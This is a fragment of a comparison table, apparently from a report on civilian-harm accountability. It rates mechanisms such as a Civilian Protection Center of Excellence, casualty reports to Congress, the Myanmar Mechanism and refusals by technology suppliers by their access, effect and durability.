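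| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Shut out of major investigations after the cuts | New training and doctrine before 2025 | In law yes, with nine of 40 staff |
| Annual casualty report to Congress | Yes, with help from Airwars | It led to rare admissions; no sign of safer strikes | So far, with large omissions |
| Myanmar Mechanism | Only from outside the country | No sign of it yet | Yes, as long as the UN pays |
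| Refusals by suppliers | Only their own business records | They delayed or moved the work | Google's pledge lasted about seven years |
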